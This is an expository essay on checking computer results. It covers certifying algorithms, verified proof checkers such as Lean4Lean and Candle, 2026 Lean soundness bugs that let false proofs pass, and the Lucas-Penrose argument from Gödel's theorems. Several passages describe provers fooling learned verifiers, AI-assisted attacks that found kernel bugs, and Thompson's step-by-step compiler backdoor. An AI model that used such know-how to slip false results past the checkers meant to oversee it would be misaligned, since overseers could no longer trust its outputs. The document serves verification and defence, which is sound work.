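A program can also supply evidence that makes its answer easy to check. Kurt Mehlhorn and his colleagues, who developed the LEDA library of programs for network and geometry problems, called programs that supply such evidence "certifying algorithms".

A program that finds the largest number dividing both 15 and 21 could output 3 together with the equation 3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21. The user checks that 3 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 15 and 21 also divides 3 × 15 − 2 × 21, which is 3, so no number larger than 3 divides both. The check involves no randomness and is convincing even if the program that found the equation is full of bugs.

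A checker can also have bugs. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) describes case studies that used formal methods to validate LEDA's result checkers, and one of the studies detected a fault. Checkers are often much shorter than the programs they check, which makes them easier to verify once and for all.

Dumas and Kaltofen consider a customer who rents computing power from a company and wants to verify a result before paying. In one of their schemes, the result is a polynomial that is determined by an n-by-n matrix and is slow to compute. After the company sends its polynomial, the customer picks a random number, and the company must send the true polynomial's value at that number, with separate evidence that the value is correct. Two different polynomials of degree n agree at no more than n numbers, so a wrong polynomial will almost always give a different value if the customer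 picks from a large enough range.

If the customer isn't available to pick a number, the company can derive one by applying a cryptographic hash function to the matrix and the polynomial. This makes it hard for the company to get a number that suits it, though that depends on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues trained neural networks, which they called self-proving models, to give evidence for their answers that a fixed verifier could check. In one task, the model had to output the greatest common divisor of two numbers a and b, along with integers x and y for which ax + by equals that divisor. Training made the model better at producing evidence that passes, but the guarantee against wrong answers comes from the verifier and holds however the model was trained.

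Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, state two properties a verifier needs when it checks a prover's answers. Completeness means that some prover can get it to accept right answers with high probability. Soundness means that no prover can get it to accept a wrong answer except with low probability. They also consider tasks that nobody has specified exactly, such as deciding whether code does what an English description asks for. For these tasks, the verifier has to learn from labelled examples, and a low average error does not guarantee soundness, because the verifier might classify nearly all ordinary code correctly and still accept a bad program that a prover found to fool it.

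### Harrison and Paulson on verifying a proof checker

Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent system of a certain kind cannot prove its own consistency. In 2008 John Harrison, who wrote the proof checker HOL Light, concluded from this that proving a proof checker consistent requires a logic that goes beyond the checker's own in at least some respects.

In 2006, Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of most of its own kernel, the roughly 400 lines of code that check each step. He proved that the logic without its axiom of infinity, which provides an infinite set, is consistent. To prove the full logic consistent, he added an axiom that provides a much larger set.

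Paulson replied that Harrison's statement could mislead people into thinking that nobody can verify a proof checker in its own logic. A checker is software whose specification is a list of axioms and rules. Whether the code follows these rules is a different question from whether the rules are consistent, and Gödel's second theorem is about consistency.

Adding "xxx is even" as an axiom to the toy system for even numbers makes the system inconsistent. But a program that correctly compares rows of x's is still a correct checker for the system, because it accepts exactly the proofs that follow the rules. Proving that the program is correct doesn't require assuming that the rules are consistent.

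Paulson is right, so version (e) depends on the specification. A logic may be able to prove that its own checker follows the rules on every input. But a consistent logic strong enough for Gödel's theorem to apply cannot prove that its checker never accepts a contradiction, because that would prove the logic's own consistency.

Using a checker to verify a proof of its own correctness can still be circular in practice. A broken checker that accepted everything would also accept that proof. Running the proof through a different checker can reduce this risk.

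### Lean4Lean

Lean is a programming language that is also used to write proofs. It has many tools that help people and AI systems write proofs, and a much smaller kernel that checks the results. The official kernel is written in C++. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a second kernel written in Lean, which can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but takes 20% to 50% longer than the official one. Because this kernel is written in Lean, people can also use Lean to prove theorems about its code.

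Lean4Lean can check its own source code. This establishes that the code and the theorems about it follow Lean's rules, as far as the checker can be trusted. Establishing that the checker is correct also requires a theorem to that effect.

In 2024 Carneiro had taken only the first steps towards this theorem. The 2026 version of *Lean4Lean* reports that he has verified the main body of the checker. He proved that its four central functions, which simplify expressions, compare them and work out their types, meet their specifications as long as the library of definitions stays fixed. He has not finished verifying the function that adds a new definition to the library, which the kernel needs to be usable. The rules for inductive types are also unfinished. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. For example, every whole number can be built from 0 by repeatedly adding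 1.

The work also relies on some statements about Lean's rules that Carneiro thought he had proved in earlier work. He later found an error in that proof, so he now lists them as conjectures. He has other ways to show that the rules are sound, but the correctness of the code depends on these conjectures in some form.

Carneiro wanted to prove that the checker always halts, but thinks Gödel's theorem probably makes this impossible in Lean, because such proofs usually need assumptions about as strong as the logic itself. In fact, Lean's rules allow some checks that never end. He therefore made the checker stop and report an error after 1,000 nested calls. This limit may make it reject some valid proofs, but it is high enough for all of Mathlib.

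Trying to verify the checker has already exposed a serious bug, which was also in the official kernel. To save time, the kernel stores a number with each expression that shows whether it contains certain variables. A sufficiently deep expression could overflow the fixed space for this number. The program then printed an error but carried on with the value 0, which means "no variables". An expression nested 2^24 (about 17 million) levels deep could therefore be used to derive a contradiction. Carneiro found the bug when he could not prove a theorem about this number and worked backwards to find out why.

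Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash instead of continuing. But Carneiro says the verification still relies on an assumption about the stored number that is false as stated, although the cases that make it false can no longer occur in practice.

### False proofs that passed in 2026

On 25 July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had made with the help of AI. Lean accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

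*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. In certain definitions of inductive types, the official kernel dropped some arguments without checking them. nanoda checked those arguments but failed to check a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof combined the bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted into an argument that the official kernel dropped. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

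Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the design of the affected part, the handling of inductive types. He had not yet verified that part. Independent checkers help most when their authors make different mistakes. An overview from Lean (2026) lists several kernels and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs that a single kernel would miss. But agreement between two checkers is weaker evidence if one is a copy of the other, or if someone has searched for an invalid proof that both accept.

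AI systems have made it easier to search for soundness bugs. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list fixes for five definite soundness bugs, two of which also affected comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The September notes from Lean (2026) describe three more that people found by using AI to attack the kernel. Another set of notes from Lean describes a false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, though the developers believe that Lean4Lean would have rejected it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

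These were mistakes in the code and would not have shown Lean's rules to be inconsistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that, for a large class of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean's rules prove exactly what standard set theory proves if it also assumes infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets. Someone who accepts that theory's conclusions about such statements can therefore accept Lean's, provided the kernel follows the rules.

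Earlier work had shown only that if either theory is consistent, so is the other. Bresolin and Mamino explain why this isn't enough to make a proof convincing. If set theory is consistent, it stays consistent when you add the axiom "set theory is inconsistent", but few people would be persuaded by a proof that relied on that axiom.

A checker can be verified more completely. Candle, a version of HOL Light, has a correctness proof that extends to the machine code the computer runs. Two of the checkers of the Riemann proof also come with formal correctness proofs. Kumar helped to write Candle, and his company uses it. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on LessWrong, he used the Collatz disproof to promote the company.

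According to the LessWrong post, both people and the language model Claude could tell that the Collatz disproof was cheating once they read it. But its author predicts that within a year some false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers. These cases are already a reason to fix and verify the kernels.

### The compiler and the hardware

A proof about a checker's code assumes that the computer carries out that code correctly. A compiler first translates the code into machine instructions, and in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, explained how a compiler can hide a trap:

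1. Change the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change it again so that whenever it translates a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
3. Translate this altered compiler into machine instructions, then remove both changes from its source code.

The source code is now clean, and someone could prove it correct. But when the old compiler binary compiles it, both changes come back, and reading the source code will never reveal them. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not create.

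One defence is to translate the same source code with a second, independent compiler and use the resulting program to translate the source code again. If the final machine instructions differ from the original ones, something may be wrong. This check fails if both compilers contain the same trap. Candle instead uses a compiler with its own correctness proof, which leaves less to trust.

An accidental bug can have a similar effect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a very short false proof of the theorem, whose real proof is famously long. The bug was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. One Lean feature lets a proof skip a long calculation by compiling a program, running it and trusting the result. A proof that uses this feature depends on the compiler and on functions like the faulty one. Carneiro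 calls the feature "unsound by design". Lean4Lean doesn't support it, and Mathlib avoids it.

The hardware can fail too. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) mentions an American missile-warning system in which a faulty chip put random digits into the number of Soviet missiles detected. No proof about the software would have prevented this. Engineers can run a calculation on several machines and compare the results, which makes an undetected fault much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

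### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the system's designers had not anticipated.

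Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, used this case to argue that a proof of correctness would not have helped. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification. The designers would have based both the program and the specification on the same simplified picture of the world, and if that picture left out the moon, the proof would have left it out too. He therefore wanted computer scientists to replace "correctness" with "relative consistency", meaning that the program and the specification agree.

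His simplest example is a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification requires numbers A and B with A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets it, then enters 14 and gets 1 and 14. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, a program could still return −1 and −14. Each time, the program meets the specification, but the specification doesn't express what the programmer wanted.

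Even a specification for a proof checker can be unclear. *AI-written Metamath verifier take II* (Goertzel, 2026) describes how the AI agent Codex completed a checker that Carneiro had begun for the proof language Metamath. The checker has separate modes to match two existing checkers, because they interpret the language's specification slightly differently. Goertzel calls the result "plausibly correct".

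Some of Smith's technical estimates are out of date. He wrote that people could verify programs of up to several hundred lines, but in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified the roughly 8,700-line core of an operating system. This does not affect his argument about specifications, although he may have undervalued what proofs achieve. He accepted that trying to prove a program correct often exposes mistakes in the specification as well as the code. And for a problem like matrix multiplication, the specification is short and covers everything the user wants.

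For systems that act in the world, Smith recommended long experience in real use. He pointed out that simulation can't replace it, because a simulation of missile attacks that leaves out the moon will never produce a false alarm caused by the moon. A program can get some of this experience from its own sensors. Smith's example is a robot that reaches for a part on a conveyor belt and uses a camera or a force sensor to check whether the part is where the program calculated.

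At Thule, people caught an error that the warning system had missed. They had information the system lacked, such as where Khrushchev was, and they had time to discuss it, so the incident may not support the claim that human minds are different. Smith thought people and computers face the same basic limit, because both have to reason from simplified pictures of the world. He was uneasy about letting a computer decide within seconds whether to launch missiles, and about asking a person to do it, for much the same reasons.

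## The argument that human minds escape these theorems

Every checker that never errs has a blind spot, as the halting proof showed. This separates programs from people only if people have no such blind spot. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's first theorem that they have none. He was attacking mechanism, the thesis that the human mind can be fully described as a machine or program. Nagel and Newman had made a milder version of the argument in the 1950s, in *Concluding Reflections*. They wrote that no single machine can solve every problem and that the brain, though it may have limits of its own, seems to work by much more powerful rules than any machine then conceived.

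### Lucas's argument

Lucas's argument has six steps:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has only so many kinds of operation and built-in assumptions.
2. Anyone can write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, which proves exactly the statements that the machine can produce as true.
3. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence. So the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
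4. People, standing outside the system, can see that the sentence is true.
5. People can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the mind is not that machine.
6. The same reasoning applies to any machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine at all.

Lucas lets the machine make random choices, as long as it chooses among operations that its rules permit. He compares step 6 to a game in which the mechanist first proposes a machine and Lucas replies with its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds this sentence to the machine's axioms, the machine becomes a different one with a different Gödel sentence, and Lucas can reply again. He grants that machines may do better than people in nearly every respect, but his argument needs only one thing that a mind can do and the machine can't.

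The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, using Turing's theorem in place of Gödel's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, this version is so close to Lucas's that it faces many of the same objections. In 1994 Penrose added a new argument that needs separate answers.

### A popular version

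The argument spread outside philosophy, for example in *Reason*'s *An Obituary for Machines of Loving Grace*. Adam Reed, then a doctoral student in mathematical psychology, wrote it to refute a 1960s committee that expected machines to take over all paid work.

Reed supposes that there is a program A that can tell, whenever a person can, whether a given program will ever reach an answer when its input is its own text. He then alters A to make a program B, which works like A except that it goes back to the start whenever A would answer "yes".

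As in the halting proof, any answer A gave about B would be wrong. So if A makes no mistakes, it never answers, and neither does B. A person can see this and correctly answer "no". Reed concludes that people "solve problems no deterministic entity could ever solve" and are therefore not deterministic.

But the proof shows only that A can't solve this problem. A one-line program that prints "no" solves it and is as deterministic as A. Each program fails to solve some problem, but Reed has not found a problem that every program fails to solve. He also assumes that the person knows A never errs. If A wrongly answered "no" about B, then B would also answer "no", and the person's "no" would be wrong too.

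### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Lucas's step 4 has the same gap. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed it out in 1960, in reply to Nagel and Newman. *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (Abramson, 2008) quotes the passage. Given a machine T with Gödel sentence U, Putnam said, he could prove only "if T is consistent, U is true". T can prove that too, just as PA proves it about its own Gödel sentence. To conclude that U is true, someone has to know that T is consistent. If T is consistent, it can't prove that it is, and Putnam thought he probably couldn't either if T were very complicated.

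The argument seems convincing when the machine is PA because most people who study PA's axioms find them obviously true. They would have no such feeling about a billion-line program that wasn't written for people to read.

Lucas spent much of his paper on this objection. He admits there is no absolute proof that the machine is consistent, but argues that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules out a formal proof inside the system, but people can use informal arguments from outside it. Lucas adds that people must assume they are consistent in order to think at all.

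Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent machine would produce any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. People sometimes contradict themselves, he argued, but they do it by mistake and withdraw one of the statements when they notice.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because a contradiction does no visible harm until somebody finds it and draws conclusions from it. Lucas mentions that the common-sense way of thinking about sets turned out to be inconsistent, yet the people who thought that way were not willing to assert just any statement. The encyclopedia also mentions "paraconsistent" logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Even if we have to assume that we are consistent, we may not be.

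Lucas (2003) gave a better reply in a later retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*. He said that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency, since nobody would take an inconsistent machine seriously as a model of the mind. Lucas can then rely on that assurance. This works against an opponent who names a machine and guarantees its consistency, but a mechanist may claim only that the mind is some machine, without knowing which one or whether it is consistent.

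### Being a machine without knowing which

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf developed this position in 1967. According to the encyclopedia, he thought Lucas had established at most that either no formal system captures everything people can prove in arithmetic, or one does but people can't understand its specification.

Suppose a scientist gives Lucas ten million pages of code and says that the program does arithmetic exactly as Lucas does. Lucas could write out the program's Gödel sentence by a tedious but mechanical procedure. But he would have to establish that the program is consistent to know that the sentence is true, and he could study the code for the rest of his life without establishing that.

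Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a review of Penrose, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) points out that outside help changes the comparison, because a machine could also learn from outside that it is consistent. Gödel's theorem limits only what the machine can prove with its own resources. To find a difference, Lucas would have to show that people can establish their own consistency without outside help, but nobody can discover their own program by introspection.

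### Programming the next move

Lucas's moves in the game follow a fixed procedure, so it should be possible to program them. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in the 1960s. He imagined a person who prints the Gödel sentence of each program in a series, and a second computer that does the same job. To make the case that people can always improve on a program, someone has to explain how they do it, and a programmer can then turn that explanation into a program.

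Lucas had already discussed a machine with a "Gödelizing operator", which adds its Gödel sentence as an axiom, then adds the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on forever. A finite rule generates this infinite list of axioms, so the whole system has another Gödel sentence that is not on the list. Lucas says that a mind that takes the rule into account can see that this sentence is also true.

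A programmer can add that sentence too and start a second infinite list, then a third, then an infinite series of lists. To continue, somebody has to find new ways to describe how far the process has gone, and these descriptions get increasingly hard to understand. No single program can produce all the correct descriptions and no incorrect ones. Lucas's argument works only if people can continue at every stage, but he has no evidence that they can. Chalmers suggests that at some point the next step becomes too complicated for us.

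The philosopher Stanisław Krajewski proved a theorem that makes the difficulty precise. Suppose that Lucas's replies follow a recipe that a program could carry out, and that for every consistent machine the recipe gives a sentence the machine does not produce. Then the replies, taken together, are inconsistent. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) explains and extends this theorem.

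The proof uses the fact that a program could print all of the replies. If the replies were consistent, this program would be a consistent machine, so the recipe would give a sentence that the program does not print. But the program does print that sentence, because it is one of the replies, so the replies must be inconsistent.

The recipe goes wrong because it also produces replies to some inconsistent machines. For example, a machine that prints every sentence also prints its own Gödel sentence. That sentence means that the machine never prints it, so it is false. To avoid this error, Lucas would have to reply only to consistent machines, and Cheng proves that no program can decide which machines those are. If people could always tell, they would differ from every program, but Lucas can't assume this difference because his argument is meant to prove it.

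*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) makes a similar objection to Penrose. A program could carry out each step in his method for getting from a machine to a Gödel sentence, so the method can hardly show that the person using it does something no program can. The paper concludes that Penrose's argument must contain an error, but doesn't say where.

### Limits that people may share

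The philosopher C. Whiteley replied to Lucas in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), calling his argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The encyclopedia credits Whiteley with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula."

If Lucas asserts the sentence and it is true, he is inconsistent. So if he is consistent, he can't assert it, which makes it true. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so. The example doesn't strictly refute Lucas, because the sentence is not a statement of arithmetic and "assert" is a looser word than "prove". But nobody would conclude from it that Lucas has a different kind of mind from his readers. His position differs from theirs only because the sentence is about him.

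Turing had answered the mathematical objection in 1950, eleven years before Lucas's paper. He replied that its supporters had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He agreed that people feel genuinely superior when they catch a machine giving a wrong answer, but thought they give too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased about it. He also noted that each such triumph is over only one machine, that another machine might answer the question correctly, and that nobody can triumph over all machines at once.

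Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior. To model a mind, the mechanist needs one particular machine, so Lucas needs only to outdo whichever machine the mechanist picks. He is right about this, because a person who could outdo every machine, taken one at a time, would not be any of them. But this doesn't affect Turing's short answer. If mechanism is true, one of those machines is equivalent to the person, and Lucas has not shown that the person could outdo that one.

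### Programs that can be wrong

In a February 1947 lecture, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (Today in Science History, *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). The theorems limit what a machine can do if it must never give a wrong answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so the fair comparison is with a machine that also makes mistakes and corrects them.

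The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed such a machine, which would adopt unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as axioms and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that the machine would still follow definite rules, so it would still have a Gödel sentence. In a footnote he says that Gödel's proof applies as long as the added formulas are "recursively enumerable", meaning that a program can list them. But when a machine can withdraw statements, there may be no program that lists the ones it keeps permanently.

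For example, suppose a program gets a formal system as input, answers "consistent" and starts searching for a contradiction. If it finds one, it changes its answer to "inconsistent" and stops. The program ends up with the right answer for every system, even though no program can list exactly the consistent ones. However, it cannot determine when an answer of "consistent" is final.

*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* extends Gödel's theorems to programs of this kind, so they have limits too. But to see that a statement is true when such a program can't establish it, a person would need to know something about all the answers the program will never withdraw, which is even harder than knowing that an ordinary system is consistent. Lucas described people as fallible but determined to root out any inconsistency they detect, and this program does the same within its one narrow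 job.

### Penrose's arguments of 1994

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not discover truths by a method they could know to be sound. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) relies on this part of his work to argue against AI, and reports his view that no computation can produce understanding.

Chalmers accepts the conclusion about knowable soundness, because a mechanist should expect it. If a sound formal system F captures our reasoning, then we can't prove that F is sound. To refute mechanism, Penrose also has to show that we could prove this. He argues that F would consist of axioms we find obviously true and rules we find obviously valid, since mathematicians don't rely on rules that seem dubious to them.

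Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain. Readers can find every line of a published proof obvious even if nobody can understand the process in their brains that makes it obvious.

Penrose's other argument, which Chalmers thinks most commentators missed, doesn't require anyone to examine F. In Chalmers's simplified version, a mathematician reasons as follows:

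1. Suppose I know that F captures my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound.
3. Adding the true statement "F captures my reasoning" to F gives a larger system, F′, which is also sound.
4. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. But I now reason with F plus that statement, so my reasoning is equivalent to F′, and F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
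6. This is a contradiction, so I can't know that F captures my reasoning.

This would still allow us to be machines that don't know which machine they are. But Chalmers thinks the result would be serious, because even brain science could never discover the right F. He found no obvious flaw at first, but after discussions with Daryl McCullough he came to think that the contradiction comes from the claim in step 2 that I know my reasoning is sound.

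To show this, he leaves F out. Let N be the statement "I do not believe N". If I believed N, I would also believe that I believe it, which contradicts N, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. So if my beliefs are consistent, I don't believe N, and N is true. I can follow this reasoning, so if I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, I will conclude that N is true. I will then believe N, and my beliefs will be inconsistent.

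This is Gödel's second theorem with "believe" in place of "prove". It assumes a few things, such as that I can do basic arithmetic and draw simple inferences, but not that I am a machine. A mind that no program could imitate would reach the same contradiction if it were certain of its own consistency, so Penrose's contradiction is not evidence against mechanism.

Penrose distinguishes the correctable mistakes that mathematicians make from the truths they find "unassailable", and claims soundness only for the latter. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this distinction vague. According to the encyclopedia, his example is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any flat map). Mathematicians accepted the proof until 1890, when Percy Heawood found it was wrong. Penrose can reply that the proof was never unassailable, but that would mean people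 can't always tell which of their beliefs are unassailable.

Logicians ran into further trouble when they tried to make Penrose's new argument exact. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro writes that the argument seems to use a notion of truth so unrestricted that its premises are inconsistent, and that the usual restrictions either break the reasoning or add further assumptions. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can express the argument straightforwardly, but it constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works.

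Penrose defended the argument again at a 2006 conference for Gödel's centenary and in a chapter published in 2011. He also infers from it that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, perhaps quantum effects in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. Chalmers comments that readers who reject the argument from Gödel have little reason to accept this physics. In 2026, Marks was still using the halting problem to argue against machine understanding. But Cheng reports that most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, though they disagree about exactly what is wrong with them.

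### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel believed that minds surpass machines, but he did not think that his theorems proved it. In a 1951 lecture he drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could solve, and possibly both. Koellner (2018) reconstructs this argument in detail in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*.

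The argument starts from the assumption that some machine proves exactly the statements people could ever prove. If people can prove only true statements, the machine is sound, so its Gödel sentence is true but the machine can't prove it. People therefore can't prove it either, and they can't disprove it because it is true. So if such a machine exists, there is a problem that people can never solve.

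Gödel said that if such a machine existed, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it proves is correct. He added that the mind would then mistake its inability to understand itself for boundlessness. Benacerraf later raised essentially this possibility against Lucas. Gödel rejected the possibility because he was convinced that human reason could in principle solve every mathematical problem. He hoped somebody would prove the side of the disjunction he favored after solving certain paradoxes about concepts, such as truth, that can apply to themselves.

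Koellner formalised the question with axioms for truth and for what an idealised human mind can prove. Gödel's disjunction follows from these axioms. But results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson imply that one cannot prove from them that the mind surpasses every machine. Koellner deliberately chose assumptions that favour Lucas. For example, the idealised mind knows every truth of basic logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe.

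Real people don't come close to this. Some proofs are too long for anyone to read, and each person produces only a finite number of statements in a lifetime. The philosopher David Boyer objected to Lucas that a program could therefore contain the whole list of a person's statements and print it. Lucas answered that he was concerned with what a living person could do, and not only with what the person ends up doing. But the further these supposed abilities extend beyond what people do in real life, the less anyone can learn about them by observing people. Avron (2020) lists several logicians and philosophers who criticise even the weaker conclusion, the disjunction.

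### A 2025 theorem about trusted AI systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved a theorem that sounds much like Lucas's conclusion. No AI system, they found, can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They define these words as follows:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know".
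- A group of people trust it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest case, A is an accurate system that judges whether programs halt and always finishes. Like the halting proof, the argument uses a program P that loops forever if A answers "halts" about it and stops otherwise. So P does halt, and people who trust A can prove it, but A can't answer "halts" without being wrong.

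Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit, which applies to tasks of finite size. The question is whether a certain program halts within T steps. People who trust A have a short proof that it doesn't, but A can't give this answer unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. Another version replaces accuracy with probabilities that are right to within 25 percentage points.

By trusting A, the person gets the premise that Putnam found missing from Nagel and Newman's argument. The person has not proved that A is accurate, and the definition doesn't require them to. Without trust, they can prove only that if A is accurate, P halts, and A may be able to prove that too. If the trust is misplaced and A answers "halts", P runs forever and the person's supposedly proved solution is false.

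A second program that also starts from the premise that A is accurate can print the same short proof. Program A can't use the premise this way, because answering "halts" would make the premise false. The theorem therefore separates A from any person or other program that relies on A.

People can end up in A's position too. Suppose a machine is programmed to ask an accountant named Alice whether it will stop. If she says yes, it runs forever, and if she says anything else, it stops. Alice never says anything false, so she can't say yes. A colleague who trusts her can correctly predict that the machine will stop, so by the theorem's standard, Alice does not reason at human level.

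Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior. Their theorem does mean that developers can't have a system that never errs and also answers every question that users who trust it can answer. But a system that replies "don't know" to such questions could still be extremely useful.

### Arithmetic and flexibility

Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would only be about recognising certain truths of arithmetic. Koellner restricts his question to mathematical output and sets aside other abilities, such as being creative or falling in love. Lucas admits that the question on which machines fail is "niggling" and even trivial. He also thinks people will one day be able to build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denies only that one machine could simulate every piece. His argument therefore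 allows a machine to have any particular flexible skill, such as abandoning a method that isn't working.

Lucas also discusses Turing's suggestion that a complex enough machine might have ideas of its own. Lucas says that if a machine began to do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it, it would have a mind of its own and would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act". But he also defines a machine as something whose behaviour follows from its construction and starting state, apart from random choices. By that definition, a program that learns is still a machine, however intelligent or unexpected its behaviour becomes, because its behaviour still follows from its construction and starting state, given its input.

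Recognising a Gödel sentence as true is also a poor test of flexibility. David Coder objected in 1969 that many people can't understand Gödel's theorem, so the argument would show at most that some logicians are not machines. People who have never heard of the theorem are still flexible enough to find another way home when they miss the last train. Coq isn't flexible in this way, but with O'Connor's proof that PA is consistent, it can check a complete proof that PA's Gödel sentence is true.

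## Experiments on how people check their work and change approach

People who argue that minds differ from programs often assume that people can change their approach and check their own work. Psychologists have measured both abilities, with mixed results. People often miss errors in their own work that they would catch in someone else's, and experts can stay stuck on a familiar idea while they believe they are looking for a better one. But people can also learn a completely new game in a couple of minutes.

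### Proofreading and spreadsheets

Many writers feel that their own work is harder to proofread than other people's. In 1993 the psychologists Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton tested this with people who had spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later they proofread their own essay, a stranger's essay they had never seen, or one they had already read in an error-free version. One of the errors was "The best part of student like is socializing."

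In an experiment by Daneman and Stainton, people caught fewer errors in their own essays than in a stranger's unfamiliar one. But they did better on a stranger's essay if they had read an error-free version first, so some familiarity helps. In a second experiment, the researchers waited two weeks before the proofreading. They concluded that writers probably miss errors in their own text because they know it extremely well, not because they wrote it.

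The spelling checker would do no worse on a manual written by its designer than on one written by a stranger. But it would miss "student like" every time, just as it misses "form" typed for "from".

Raymond Panko, who studied spreadsheet errors at the University of Hawaii, and Ralph Sprague asked students to build a deliberately simple spreadsheet for pricing the construction of a wall. About a third of the spreadsheets had errors. When some of the students checked their own work for mistakes, they corrected only a small share of the faulty spreadsheets.

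In another experiment, Panko planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked students to find them. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. These results can't be compared directly with those of the first experiment, because the spreadsheets and errors were different. They do show that inspection helps and that more inspectors help more, though groups of three still missed about one in six errors in a small spreadsheet.

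### Judging one's own arguments

Comparing an author with an inspector usually doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because one of them may be better at the task. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by tricking people into inspecting their own work as if it were someone else's.

Experimenters recruited 237 people online and gave each five short logic problems. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote an argument for it. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the experimenters falsely told participants that they had chosen a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as somebody else's.

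Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed the switch. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones.

Some of these rejections may have come from loyalty, because participants could keep what they took to be their own answer by doing nothing. But loyalty alone would not make them reject bad arguments more often than good ones. The share of this group with the right answer rose from 41% before the switch to 62% afterwards, although many people also gave up a correct answer.

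In a second experiment, 174 people gave quick answers to problems and then wrote an argument for each one. They could change their answers as they wrote. On one problem, they changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. So writing out their reasons hardly helped them tell good answers from bad. The experimenters then showed them their own arguments for that problem as if a stranger had written them. Those who didn't notice rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right answers.

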